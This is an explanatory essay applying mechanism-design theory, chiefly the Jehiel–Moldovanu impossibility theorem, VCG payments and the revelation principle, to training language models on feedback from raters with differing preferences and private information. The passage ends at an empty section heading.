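# Does the Jehiel–Moldovanu impossibility theorem limit training language models on diverse human feedback?

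## Human feedback as a set of reports

Developers train large language models in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. During post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, including how it answers questions, when it declines and what tone it takes. Much of this shaping relies on people judging the model's answers. The developer then trains the model towards the answers they judged better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

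The people who give feedback want different things from a model and know different things about the world. A developer who trains a single model for everyone therefore has to make one collective decision from knowledge spread among many people. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1960s in a field called mechanism design, and one of its negative results seems to apply here. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved that when people hold several independent pieces of private information, some of which matter to others, no scheme that relies on their reports can in general reach the best collective choice, even if it can pay them. Whether the result carries over to model training depends on what people report when they give feedback and what the developer does with those reports.

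### From comparisons to a trained model

Feedback can be numerical ratings, written critiques or example answers for the system to copy. The most common form in RLHF is the comparison, in which a rater sees a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one. A rater here is anyone whose ratings, comparisons or votes go into training. When raters rank several answers at once, developers often break the ranking into pairs.

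*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into four stages. The developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on good examples, then collects comparisons, then fits a reward model to them, and finally trains the language model against the reward model. The reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives every answer y to a prompt x a single number. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ depend only on the gap between their scores:

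P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of the time. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, this means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(score of the preferred answer − score of the other))).

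No term in that sum records who made the comparison. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 prefer the first. If no other data bear on the pair, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 70 raters firmly prefer the first answer and 30 firmly prefer the second, or all 100 are unsure and each would pick the first answer 70% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When the conflicts are real, the fit combines the preferences of people who disagree, so it works as a voting rule whether or not anyone chose one.

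In the last stage the developer adjusts the language model itself. For each prompt x the model has a probability distribution π(· | x) over possible answers, and training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from π₀, the model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when the two are identical. The positive number β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty is there because raters have compared only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give, so the scores are least reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw, and training on the score alone could push the model towards such text.

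The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives the two answers with the gap of 0.85 equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model would choose between them in the ratio 70 to 30, just as the raters did. With β = 0.1 it would give the minority's answer about once in 4,800 times. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that, under a light penalty, even a small gap in score can shift a lot of probability. So the weight that 30 dissenting raters carry in the final model depends on β as well as on their number.

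Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranged the formula above so that the comparisons train the language model directly, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a class of methods that descend from it. The original version of Direct Preference Optimization still assumes that one hidden reward function lies behind everyone's choices.

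### The pipeline as a mechanism

In economics, a mechanism is a procedure in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces this definition to Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1960. RLHF fits the definition, as do markets, auctions and elections.

Suppose a developer must choose among three ways for a model to respond when someone asks about combining two medicines. Under A, the model gives a full answer with doses; under B, it declines and sends the user to a pharmacist; under C, it gives a short answer with a warning. The raters' messages are their ratings or comparisons, and the outcome is the trained model's behaviour. A mechanism may also include transfers, which are sums of money that participants pay or receive under its rules. The relevant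 transfers are those that vary with the messages. A flat hourly wage doesn't affect what a rater should report, because it is the same whatever the rater says.

Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, call a mechanism "message-driven" if its outcome and all transfers depend only on what participants report. The pipeline above is message-driven, with every transfer set to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, observe that most algorithms for combining several groups' preferences in one model also use no payments and ignore incentives. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that earlier work on learning from preferences largely assumed that people report truthfully.

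A rater's type is everything the rater privately knows that bears on the choice. Bergemann and colleagues divide it into a preference type, θ, and a private signal, s. The preference type is what the rater wants. For example, one rater might hate vague answers, and another might prefer a model that errs towards caution. The private signal is information about the state of the world, ω, which nobody knows for certain and which affects how good each outcome is. In the medicines case, ω might be how often people are harmed by misreading dosing advice, and a rater who once worked at a pharmacy counter has a signal about it that other raters lack.

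Rater i's satisfaction with outcome x, once the facts are in, is u_i(x, ω, θ_i). Since nobody knows ω, the value that matters when the developer chooses is the expectation of this quantity, given all the raters' signals taken together:

v_i(x, θ_i, s₁, …, s_n) = E[u_i(x, ω, θ_i) | s₁, …, s_n].

Values are private when each rater's value for an outcome depends only on that rater's own type. They are interdependent when it also depends on what others know. A simple test is whether a rater whose tastes stayed the same would revise a valuation after learning what the other raters know. A rater who likes behaviour A because detailed answers are a pleasure to read, and who would like it just as much after hearing from the pharmacist, has private values. If learning of the pharmacist's experience would lower that rater's opinion of A, values are interdependent. Disagreement alone doesn't make values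 interdependent, because two raters can want opposite things and still have private values.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, illustrate interdependence with oil prospectors who bid for the right to drill on the same land. One of them has run a geological test. The result bears on how much oil lies there, and so on what the land is worth to every bidder, though only one bidder has seen it. (Dasgupta and Maskin say "common values" for the same thing.)

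An outcome is efficient when it maximises the sum of the participants' values, given everything they jointly know. This requires a common scale, so economists measure values in money. Transfers drop out of the sum because they only move money between parties. For language models, the natural objective also subtracts a penalty for drift from a starting model, and both Bergemann and colleagues and Sun and colleagues have the designer maximise this penalised total. The RLHF objective has the same form, with one fitted reward function in place of the sum.

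A mechanism is incentive compatible when truthful reporting is each participant's best choice, provided the others report truthfully. Efficiency is a separate requirement, since a rule may pick the best behaviour for any set of honest reports and still give raters good reason to report dishonestly.

### The revelation principle

A comparison conveys a single bit about two answers, but letting raters say more, through sliders, essays, interviews or several rounds of discussion, would not remove the limits that incentives impose. This follows from the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first formulated in 1973 and several economists independently extended over the following years. It holds that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism, one that simply asks participants for their types, can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism.

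To prove this, suppose the developer has designed a questionnaire and the raters are in equilibrium, so each answers in the way that serves them best, given how the others answer. A rater of type t gives the answers m(t), which may be exaggerated. Now replace the questionnaire with a program. Each rater reports a type to the program, which fills in the old questionnaire for them, entering m(t) for anyone who reports t. If the raters report honestly, the outcome and transfers are the same as before. If a rater of type t reported another type t′, the program would enter m(t′). But the rater could have entered m(t′) in the original questionnaire, and in equilibrium would not have gained by it. Reporting honestly to the program is therefore a best choice. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes the program as a trustworthy mediator who works out everybody's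 lies for them, and explains that this works because in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

The principle is most useful for showing that a goal is out of reach. If no incentive-compatible direct mechanism achieves the goal, no mechanism does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) applies this to the sale of a piano, where buyer and seller each know only their own valuation. No incentive-compatible direct mechanism with voluntary participation produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the piano more than the seller does, so no form of haggling can do so either. Likewise, if no rule for outcomes and transfers can produce the efficient behaviour while making it best for raters to state their types truthfully, a richer questionnaire will not produce it.

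The revelation principle concerns only incentives. A richer questionnaire may well be worth having for other reasons, since a comparison can leave out information that an honest rater would gladly report. The direct mechanism, which asks raters to report their complete types, is a device for proofs, and no rater could actually write down a complete type. The principle guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium of that mechanism, and there may be worse ones. It covers procedures that use the messages participants choose to send.

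### Truthful reports under private values

When raters' values are private, a general method can make direct reporting work. Suppose two raters value the three behaviours as follows, in some unit of money.

| | A: full answer | B: decline | C: short answer with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 6 |

C is efficient. Suppose the developer asks for these numbers, adds them up and picks the behaviour with the highest total. Rater 1 then has a reason to lie. If rater 1 claims that A is worth 10, A's total rises to 10 and the developer picks A. Rater 1 then gets a value of 5 instead of 2, but the true total falls from 6 to 5.

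The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the temptation by charging each participant for the effect of their report on the others. The charge is the highest total the others could get without the participant, minus the total they get from the behaviour chosen. Without rater 1, rater 2 could get at most 4, and rater 2 already gets 4 from C, so rater 1 pays 0. Without rater 2, the developer would choose A, which is worth 5 to rater 1. Rater 1 gets only 2 from C, so rater 2 pays 3. After payment, rater 1 is left with 2 and rater 2 with 1.

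Now these lies leave each rater worse off. If rater 1 reports 10 for A, A still wins, but rater 2 loses the 4 that C would have brought. Rater 1 therefore pays 4 for an outcome worth 5 and ends with 1, instead of the 2 from reporting honestly. If rater 2 exaggerates the value of B to 10, B wins. Rater 1 gets nothing from B and would have had 5 from A, so rater 2 pays 5 for an outcome worth 4 and loses 1 instead of gaining 1.

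This arithmetic follows from a general argument. A participant's net gain equals their own value for the chosen behaviour, plus the value the others report for it, minus an amount the participant cannot influence. Because the mechanism picks the behaviour with the highest total reported value, reporting truthfully maximises the participant's net gain. This holds whatever the others report, which is more than incentive compatibility requires.

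William Vickrey had the basic idea in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked it out for public projects in 1971 and 1973. Their work surprised economists, who had generally believed people would never reveal what a shared good was worth to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says the main drawback is that the payments need not balance. In the example, the developer collects 3. Returning the money to the raters would spoil their incentive to report truthfully, and throwing it away would be a waste.

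Both raters in this example have three-dimensional types, with one number for each behaviour, and reporting truthfully is still best for them. Adding dimensions would not change that. Sun and colleagues model several groups that share the fine-tuning of a language model. Each group's private information includes an entire reward model, with a separate number for every possible answer. Without payments, a group can gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, as long as it values at least two answers differently and gives even the worst some positive value. A VCG payment, adapted to allow for the drift penalty, makes truthful reporting best for every group regardless of what the others report. They also ran simulations with Llama-2 7B, an open language model, in which one group wanted harmless answers and the other funny ones. Exaggerating was beneficial without payments, but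 truthful reporting did best under the payment rule in every case they tried.

The argument does need private values. Under that assumption, rater 1's report affects rater 1's payment only by helping to select the behaviour, because the report doesn't change the numbers that describe rater 2's values. Suppose instead that rater 1 is the one with the pharmacy experience, and that this experience ought to change what B and C are worth to rater 2. The developer would then have to work out rater 2's values partly from rater 1's report, so rater 1 could change the payment by misreporting. The same problem arises in the simplest VCG mechanism, the auction of one item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Dasgupta and Maskin show that this auction is efficient under private values but can be inefficient when one bidder's information affects another's valuation.

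The raters whose feedback trains language models differ in what they want and what they know, and what one rater knows may be relevant to how good an answer is for another. Does Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem therefore limit how well any training scheme that relies on the raters' reports can do?

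## The theorem and why it holds

VCG payments can fail under interdependent values. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that with multidimensional types, generally no other payment rule fixes this, however much the designer can spend.

### The model

N participants, whom economists call agents, face K possible outcomes, and the mechanism must choose one. Each agent's type is a list of numbers. Jehiel and Moldovanu call these numbers signals, whether they concern tastes or facts, and allow one for every pairing of an outcome with an agent who might care about it. Write s_ji(k) for agent j's signal about what outcome k is worth to agent i. With three outcomes and 100 agents, each type would contain 300 signals. Agent i's value for outcome k is a weighted sum of the signals that bear on it, one from each agent:

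v_i(k) = Σ_j a_ji(k) · s_ji(k).

The weight a_ji(k) measures how strongly agent j's signal affects agent i's value. Values are private when every weight between two different agents is zero. Everyone, including the designer, knows the weights, so only the signals are hidden. An agent's payoff is the agent's value for the outcome plus any transfer the agent receives.

The types of different agents are statistically independent, so one agent's signals reveal nothing about another's. The signals within one agent's type may be correlated, but none is fully determined by the others.

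Jehiel and Moldovanu let the designer compel participation, subsidise the agents from outside and keep any surplus. In the piano sale, by contrast, the obstacle depended on both parties being free to walk away. They also require truthful reporting to be best only on average over the others' types, not for every type the others might have. Because the impossibility holds under these lenient conditions, it also holds under stricter ones.

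Earlier impossibility results required more of the mechanism or covered fewer situations. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit Williams and Radner's 1988 paper, *Informational Externalities and the Scope of Efficient Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, with showing that efficiency is generally impossible if truth-telling must be best whatever the others report. In 1992 Eric Maskin observed that a single-item auction generally cannot be efficient when a buyer's valuation depends on a multidimensional signal. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, point out that Maskin's argument used the stronger ex post requirement, under which an agent who has learned everyone else's type must still want to report truthfully. Dasgupta and Maskin then proved a version for single-item auctions without this requirement.

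### What truthful reporting implies

Take one agent and suppose that everyone else reports truthfully. Write s(k) for this agent's signal about the agent's own value for outcome k, and a(k) for its weight. If the agent reports a type t, the mechanism chooses outcome k with some probability q_k(t), averaged over the types the others might have. The agent's expected payoff from that report is

Σ_k a(k) · s(k) · q_k(t) + c(t).

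The last term, c(t), combines the expected transfer with whatever the others' signals add to the agent's value. It depends on the agent's report but not on its true type, because signals are independent across agents. If an agent's own signals gave clues about the others', its expectation of c(t) for the same report would vary with its true type.

For any fixed report, then, the payoff is a linear function of the agent's true signals. Plotted above the space of types, this payoff is a flat, tilted sheet, and each possible report has its own sheet. In an incentive-compatible mechanism, no report gives the agent a higher payoff than the truthful one, so the truthful payoff, U(s), is the height of the highest sheet above each type s. This makes U convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl.

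A convex surface is smooth almost everywhere, and where it is smooth it has the same slope as the sheet that touches it. In the direction of s(k), that slope is

∂U/∂s(k) = a(k) · q_k(s).

In words, good news about outcome k benefits the agent only to the extent that the mechanism is likely to choose k.

The slopes in different directions have to fit together. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained between two points is the same by every path. In terms of calculus, the slope in direction k must change with s(m) at the same rate as the slope in direction m changes with s(k):

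a(k) · ∂q_k/∂s(m) = a(m) · ∂q_m/∂s(k).

The theorem depends on this equality of cross-derivatives. When a type is a single number, no such condition arises, because there is no second direction in which to differentiate.

Transfers do not appear in the equation. Once the probabilities are fixed, they determine the agent's expected transfers up to a constant, so the designer has almost no freedom in setting them. Conversely, if the slopes fit together and rise in the way a convex surface requires, transfers exist that make truth-telling best. Whether any transfer scheme can work therefore depends only on the probabilities. Efficiency determines the outcome for every combination of types, and hence the probabilities. The remaining step is to check whether they satisfy the equation.

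### Information that matters only to others

Dasgupta and Maskin give an example with two oil drillers who compete for one tract of land. Each driller has tested a different half of the tract, and privately knows the quantity of oil in that half, q, and their own drilling cost, c. Oil sells for 1 per unit and the winner gets the oil from both halves, so winning is worth q₁ + q₂ − c₁ to driller 1 and q₁ + q₂ − c₂ to driller 2. The oil is worth the same to both, so it is efficient for the driller with the lower cost to win.

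Suppose driller 1 has found 10 units and has a cost of 5. In a second case, it has found 12 units and has a cost of 7. Driller 1's payoff depends on its type only through the difference q₁ − c₁, which is 5 in both cases, so each bid gives it the same payoff in both. Yet if driller 2's cost is 6, driller 1 should win in the first case and lose in the second.

Relying on agents to report honestly when they are indifferent between two reports works only in rare cases. Suppose driller 2's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 11. An efficient auction would then give driller 1 a 60% chance of winning with a cost of 5 and a 40% chance with a cost of 7. Payments could be set so that a driller whose difference is exactly 5 is indifferent between the two reports. But a driller with a difference of 5.1 gains slightly more from winning and would strictly prefer the report with the 60%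 chance, while a driller with 4.9 would prefer the other. Driller 1's payoff, plotted against the difference, therefore has a kink at 5, where its slope jumps from at most 0.4 to at least 0.6. Efficiency would require such a jump at every value of the difference, since costs of 5 and 7 are possible at each value. But the slope is a probability of winning, which never falls as the difference rises and cannot exceed 1, so it can jump by 0.2 at most five times.

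Dasgupta and Maskin set indifference aside by considering only equilibria in which a buyer who faces the same decision behaves the same way. Jehiel and Moldovanu don't need this restriction, because a convex surface has kinks only at a negligible set of types.

Maskin's 1992 example has the same structure. Each bidder's type has a private part and a common part, and each bidder values the item at their own private part plus a multiple of the sum of the two common parts. For the drillers, the private part is minus the cost, the common part is the quantity of oil, and the multiple is 1. Jehiel and Moldovanu rewrite each bidder's type so that one number contains everything in it that matters to that bidder. For driller 1, this number is q₁ − c₁, and the other number, q₁, then matters only to driller 2.

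Their general result applies when an agent has a stake in some outcome k and also holds a signal that affects only another agent's value for k. If k is efficient for some types of the other agents and not for others, no efficient mechanism is incentive compatible. This is because the signal does not affect its owner's payoff, so U has zero slope with respect to the signal. The equality of cross-derivatives then implies that the probability of k cannot vary with the signal, but efficiency requires it to vary.

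This argument depends on the agent having a stake in the outcome. An outside geologist who knew q₁ and had no interest in who won could report it for a flat fee. Driller 1 cannot be disinterested in this way, because any report that changes its chance of winning also changes its payoff.

Jehiel and Moldovanu also give the rival's common part its own weight, b, and show that efficiency fails even when b is very close to zero. Even weak interdependence therefore prevents exact efficiency. But the result does not measure the loss, and a designer who ignored a very weak dependence would lose very little.

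In their 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu call this first impossibility "not too surprising". A mechanism attaches one payment to each outcome, but here that payment would have to elicit two separate pieces of information about that outcome.

### Information that matters to its owner

The harder case is when there are as many signals as payments. Suppose each agent has exactly one signal per outcome, and each signal affects everyone's value for its outcome, perhaps with different weights. There are then K of each, and no agent holds a signal that matters only to others. Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem covers this case, but Dasgupta and Maskin's example does not, as they acknowledge.

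In a simple example, there are two outcomes, A and B, and two agents. Agent 1 has two signals, sA and sB, and values A at sA and B at sB. Agent 2 also values A at sA, but values B at d, a number that only agent 2 knows. So sA and sB both have weight 1 in agent 1's values, while in agent 2's values sA has weight 1 and sB has weight 0. For instance, A might be a model that answers medical questions in full, and B a model that declines to answer them. Then sA could be evidence about how useful full answers are to anybody, and sB could be agent 1's personal liking for caution.

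If a report by agent 1 leads to A with probability p, agent 1's expected payoff is

sB + p · (sA − sB) + the expected transfer.

The first term is the same for every report, so agent 1's choice among reports depends only on sA − sB. The total value of A is 2sA and the total value of B is sB + d, so A is efficient when 2sA − sB is greater than d. The table shows two types of agent 1 when d is 1.5.

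| Agent 1's type (sA, sB) | Total value of A | Total value of B | Efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | B |
| (2, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | A |

Both types have sA − sB = 0, so they rank all reports the same way, and no transfer can make them behave differently from each other. As with the drillers, indifference allows exceptions only for a negligible set of types.

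The conflict is visible on a graph with sA on the horizontal axis and sB on the vertical. An incentive-compatible mechanism must give the same probabilities to all types along a line of slope 1, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). An efficient mechanism must give the same probabilities to all types along a line of slope 2, such as (1, 1) and (2, 3), because 2sA − sB is constant along that line. Steps along the two kinds of line lead from any type to any nearby type, so the probabilities in a mechanism with both properties could not depend on agent 1's information at all, which would make the mechanism inefficient.

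Agent 2 causes no trouble in this example, since d affects nobody else. One agent with two signals is enough to make efficiency impossible.

### The congruence condition

For efficiency to be possible, the two slopes must agree. Jehiel and Moldovanu's congruence condition states this for any number of agents and outcomes. For agent i and any two outcomes k and m that both have some chance of being efficient, given agent i's type, it requires

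a_ii(k) / a_ii(m) = Σ_j a_ij(k) / Σ_j a_ij(m).

The left side is the ratio of how much agent i's two signals matter to agent i, and the right side is the same ratio for everyone together, including agent i. In the example, the left side is 1/1 = 1 and the right side is (1 + 1)/(1 + 0) = 2, so the condition fails.

The 2005 survey contains a short proof. Write T(k) for the total weight Σ_j a_ij(k), and imagine that every agent cared about the total value of the outcome instead of their own. Simply choosing the efficient outcome, with no transfers, would then make truth-telling best for everyone, since all of them would want exactly what the mechanism was trying to achieve. The efficient probabilities must therefore satisfy the equality of cross-derivatives for these imaginary agents:

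T(k) · ∂q_k/∂s(m) = T(m) · ∂q_m/∂s(k).

These probabilities depend only on which outcome is efficient for which types, so the equation still holds when the agents are self-interested. But if self-interested agents are to report truthfully, the same probabilities must also satisfy

a(k) · ∂q_k/∂s(m) = a(m) · ∂q_m/∂s(k).

Dividing one equation by the other gives a(k)/a(m) = T(k)/T(m), which is the congruence condition. The division is valid as long as the derivatives are not zero, meaning that a change in the agent's signals can change the efficient choice between k and m.

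The first of these equations comes from a direct calculation in the original proof. A small rise in s(m) takes probability from k only where the others' types make k and m tie for best, and it shifts the border between the two outcomes at a rate proportional to T(m). A small rise in s(k) shifts the same border the other way, at a rate proportional to T(k).

The impossibility does not depend on linear values, though they keep the formula simple. With nonlinear values, the private and social rates must agree locally, on average over the cases in which the two outcomes tie. The impossibility also does not require an agent to have a separate signal for every outcome. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that similar results hold whenever at least one agent's type has two or more dimensions.

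### How special the exceptions are

The congruence condition is an equation, and weights chosen without regard to it will almost never satisfy it. To see this in the example, let agent 1's signals have weights wA and wB in agent 2's values, each somewhere between 0 and 1. Agent 1's own weights are still 1 and 1, so the condition becomes

1 = (1 + wA)/(1 + wB),

which holds only when wA = wB. All the possible pairs of weights fill a square, and the pairs that satisfy the condition lie on its diagonal. A diagonal has no area, so a pair picked at random from the square would land on it with probability zero. This is what it means for the condition to hold only on a set of measure zero. With more agents and outcomes the space of weights has more dimensions, but the condition still confines them to a thin slice of it. Jehiel and Moldovanu call the cases that satisfy it nongeneric.

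When wA and wB are both 0, agent 1's information matters to nobody else. If the same is true of every agent, values are private and the VCG mechanism works. When both weights are 1, agent 1's signals matter to agent 2 exactly as they matter to agent 1. The condition holds in both cases, and also for a pair such as 0.5 and 0.5. More generally, it holds whenever an agent's signals matter to the others in the same proportions as they matter to the agent. Efficiency therefore breaks down only if signals have several dimensions, values are interdependent, and the private and social proportions differ.

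The 2005 survey describes a further exception. Two objects are for sale to two bidders, and each bidder has one signal about each object. Owning both objects is worth exactly the sum of owning each. The problem then splits into two separate auctions, each with one-dimensional information. Running a second-price auction for each object is efficient if a bidder's signal affects the rival's value less than the bidder's own. If the objects are worth more or less together than apart, the problem no longer splits this way and efficiency generally fails.

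The weights that satisfy the condition have measure zero among all conceivable weights, but weights in real situations are not chosen at random. Economists often use the private values model, although it belongs to this negligible set. Whether a given group of people satisfies the condition depends on what its members know and whom that information concerns. If wA and wB differ only slightly, exact efficiency is still impossible, but the private and social lines on the graph are nearly parallel and the unavoidable mistakes are small.

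### The best available compromise

When there are only two outcomes, it is possible to work out the best that an incentive-compatible mechanism can do. Since agent 1's behaviour can reveal only sA − sB, the designer should ask for that difference and base the choice on the average of 2sA − sB among types that share it. Suppose sA and sB are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3. The average is then

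1.5 + 1.5 · (sA − sB),

and the mechanism should choose A when this exceeds d. It rises with sA − sB, so suitable payments can make truthful reporting best.

The average is 1.5 for both (1, 1) and (2, 2). If d is 1.4, the mechanism chooses A for both types. A is efficient for (2, 2), but for (1, 1) it yields a total of 2 when B would have yielded 2.4, so the agents together lose 0.4. If d is 3, the mechanism chooses B for both types, which is efficient.

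With three or more outcomes, this shortcut is generally unavailable. Each pair of outcomes has its own set of lines along which an agent's preference between the two stays the same, and Jehiel and Moldovanu found no obvious way to combine the pairs into a single number for the agent to report. The designer would have to find the probabilities with the highest expected total value among all those whose slopes fit together. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this a difficult problem and leave it to future work.

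## Which assumptions the impossibility needs

Multidimensional types alone do not make efficiency impossible, although that is a common summary of the theorem. VCG payments work in Sun and colleagues' model, where types have a great many dimensions. Bergemann and colleagues write in their abstract that standard message-driven mechanisms cannot implement efficient allocations "when agents have multidimensional types", but the impossibility in their model also depends on interdependent values.

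### Private values

Private values can include caring about what others get. In their 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu distinguish this from caring about what others know. A telecoms firm that buys a mobile licence earns less if a strong rival also holds one, so it cares who else wins. If its rivals have private forecasts of demand, it would also revise its own valuation on learning them. VCG payments can deal with the firm's concern about who else wins, in any number of dimensions, but not with its valuation's dependence on rivals' forecasts.

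A rater can therefore care a great deal about how a model answers strangers and still have private values. For example, a rater might object on principle to the model giving anyone dosing advice.

### One-dimensional types

Suppose instead that values are interdependent, but each agent's type is a single number, s_i, which affects the value of every outcome. Agent i's value for outcome k is then Σ_j a_ji(k) · s_j. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that an efficient, incentive-compatible mechanism exists if, for every agent i and every pair of outcomes k and m,

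a_ii(k) > a_ii(m) implies Σ_j a_ij(k) > Σ_j a_ij(m).

If good news for agent i favours k over m for that agent, it must also favour k over m for everyone taken together. This is the weak congruence condition, an example of what economists call a single-crossing condition. The congruence condition for multidimensional types requires two ratios to be equal, but the weak condition requires only that two orderings agree. A small change in the weights usually leaves an ordering intact, so the weak condition can hold in ordinary cases and not just by coincidence.

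For example, suppose agent 1 values A at s and B at 0, while agent 2 values A at s and B at 3. A is efficient when 2s is greater than 3, which means s is above 1.5. An ordinary VCG mechanism would charge agent 1 for agent 2's loss from A, which is 3 − s, so agent 1 could lower the charge by exaggerating s. To prevent this, the mechanism can instead calculate the loss at the threshold, where s is 1.5 and agent 2 loses 1.5. Agent 1 then pays 1.5 for A however far its report is above the threshold, so it wants A exactly when A is efficient. With more outcomes, the agent pays a similar charge for each threshold its report crosses. The designer doesn't need to know how likely the different types are, and the types may be correlated.

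The condition can fail. Suppose agent 1 sells a supplement that full answers tend to recommend, s is its profit from those sales, and the sales harm agent 2 by twice that amount. If agent 2 values A at 3 − 2s and B at 0, the total for A is s + (3 − 2s) = 3 − s, so A is efficient only when s is below 3. But agent 1 wants A more as s rises. A seller with a high s would pay any price for A that a seller with a low s would pay, so no payment can produce A for low values of s and B for high ones.

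The impossibility depends on the dimension of the whole type, including the preference type. Bergemann and colleagues construct a case in which every signal is a single number and payoffs satisfy the kind of ordering condition under which earlier work had found efficient mechanisms. In their case, no message-driven mechanism is efficient if truth-telling must remain each agent's best choice once they know the others' types.

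Packing several numbers into one does not help either. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that this is always possible without losing information, for instance by interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to get 0.1324. But an agent's value would then jump up and down as the packed number rose, so the designer could no longer treat a higher number as better news.

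### Correlated types

The theorem assumes that agents' types are independent. When types are correlated, the designer can tell an agent's types apart by offering side bets on other agents' reports.

In the earlier example, no transfer could separate agent 1's types (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose now that agent 2's number d is either low or high, and that agent 1's evidence helps to predict which. Type (1, 1) thinks d is low with probability 2/3, and type (2, 2) thinks it is high with probability 2/3. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, uses beliefs like these to construct a pair of bets. Here, anyone who reports (1, 1) would have to accept a bet that pays λ if agent 2 reports a low d and costs 2λ if agent 2 reports a high one. An honest type (1, 1) expects to break even:

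(2/3) · λ − (1/3) · 2λ = 0.

A type (2, 2) who takes the same bet expects to lose λ. Anyone who reports (2, 2) gets the mirror-image bet. If λ is more than agent 1 could gain by changing the outcome, agent 1 does best by reporting honestly, and the designer can choose the efficient outcome.

Crémer and McLean (1988) and McAfee and Reny (1992) gave conditions under which a designer can capture all of the participants' gains by using the correlation between their types. These mechanisms are efficient, because capturing all the gains requires making them as large as possible. Jehiel and Moldovanu noted that this work did not cover a continuum of multidimensional types that matter to other participants, but suspected that correlation would help there too. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2003) found that it does in *Efficient Design with Multidimensional, Continuous Types, and Interdependent Valuations*.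 When participants' types are related, transfers that sum to zero can make honest reporting an approximate equilibrium for any decision rule, including the efficient one.

The bets are hard to use in practice because their stakes grow without limit as the types approach independence. If each type gives its own forecast a probability of p, a correct forecast has to win λ(1 − p)/(2p − 1) and a wrong one has to lose λp/(2p − 1). With λ at $10 and p at 2/3, agent 1 wins $10 or loses $20. With p at 0.51 it wins $245 or loses $255, and with p at 0.501 the stakes are about $2,500 either way. Participants who dislike risk or have little money could not accept such bets. Participants could also collude. Agent 1 could report (1, 1) while agent 2 reports a low d, and the two could share the winnings.

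The designer must also know the participants' beliefs. If type (1, 1) actually thinks d is low with probability 0.6, it expects to lose 0.2λ on the bet meant for it. If it thinks the probability is 0.4, it would do better to lie and take the other bet. A designer could instead settle bets against data that arrive after the outcome, but the mechanism would then no longer be message-driven.

Neeman's main objection is that bets reveal only what people believe about each other. Preferences can be inferred from those beliefs only if no two types have the same beliefs but different preferences. In Neeman's example, two people decide whether to pay for a public good. Enthusiasts value the good at 1 and expect the other person to be an enthusiast, while sceptics value it at 0 and expect another sceptic. Bets can tell these two types apart. Neeman then adds a third type, people who value the good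 at 0 but share the enthusiasts' expectations. They would choose the same bets as the enthusiasts, so an enthusiast can pose as one of them to avoid paying. Neeman proves that when people may refuse to contribute and there is no outside subsidy, the probability of providing the good falls towards zero as the group grows, even if types are highly correlated.

The designer in Jehiel and Moldovanu's model can compel participation and pay subsidies, so the bets only have to reveal information that matters to other people. If agent 1's forecast of d depends only on the evidence sA, bets can reveal sA. Ordinary payments can then reveal the taste sB, which matters to nobody else. But bets on other people's reports can't reveal evidence that doesn't help its owner predict those reports. For example, a pharmacist may know of a rare interaction between medicines and learn nothing from it about what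 other raters will say.

Economists disagree about how often beliefs determine preferences. Heifetz and Neeman argued in 2006 that models with this property form a negligible set in both the geometric and measure-theoretic senses. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* replies that the property is typical in a topological sense if types have finitely many dimensions and people form beliefs about a rich enough set of things. A set can be negligible in one of these senses and typical in another, so neither result settles how a real group of raters would behave.

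### Honesty whatever the others' types

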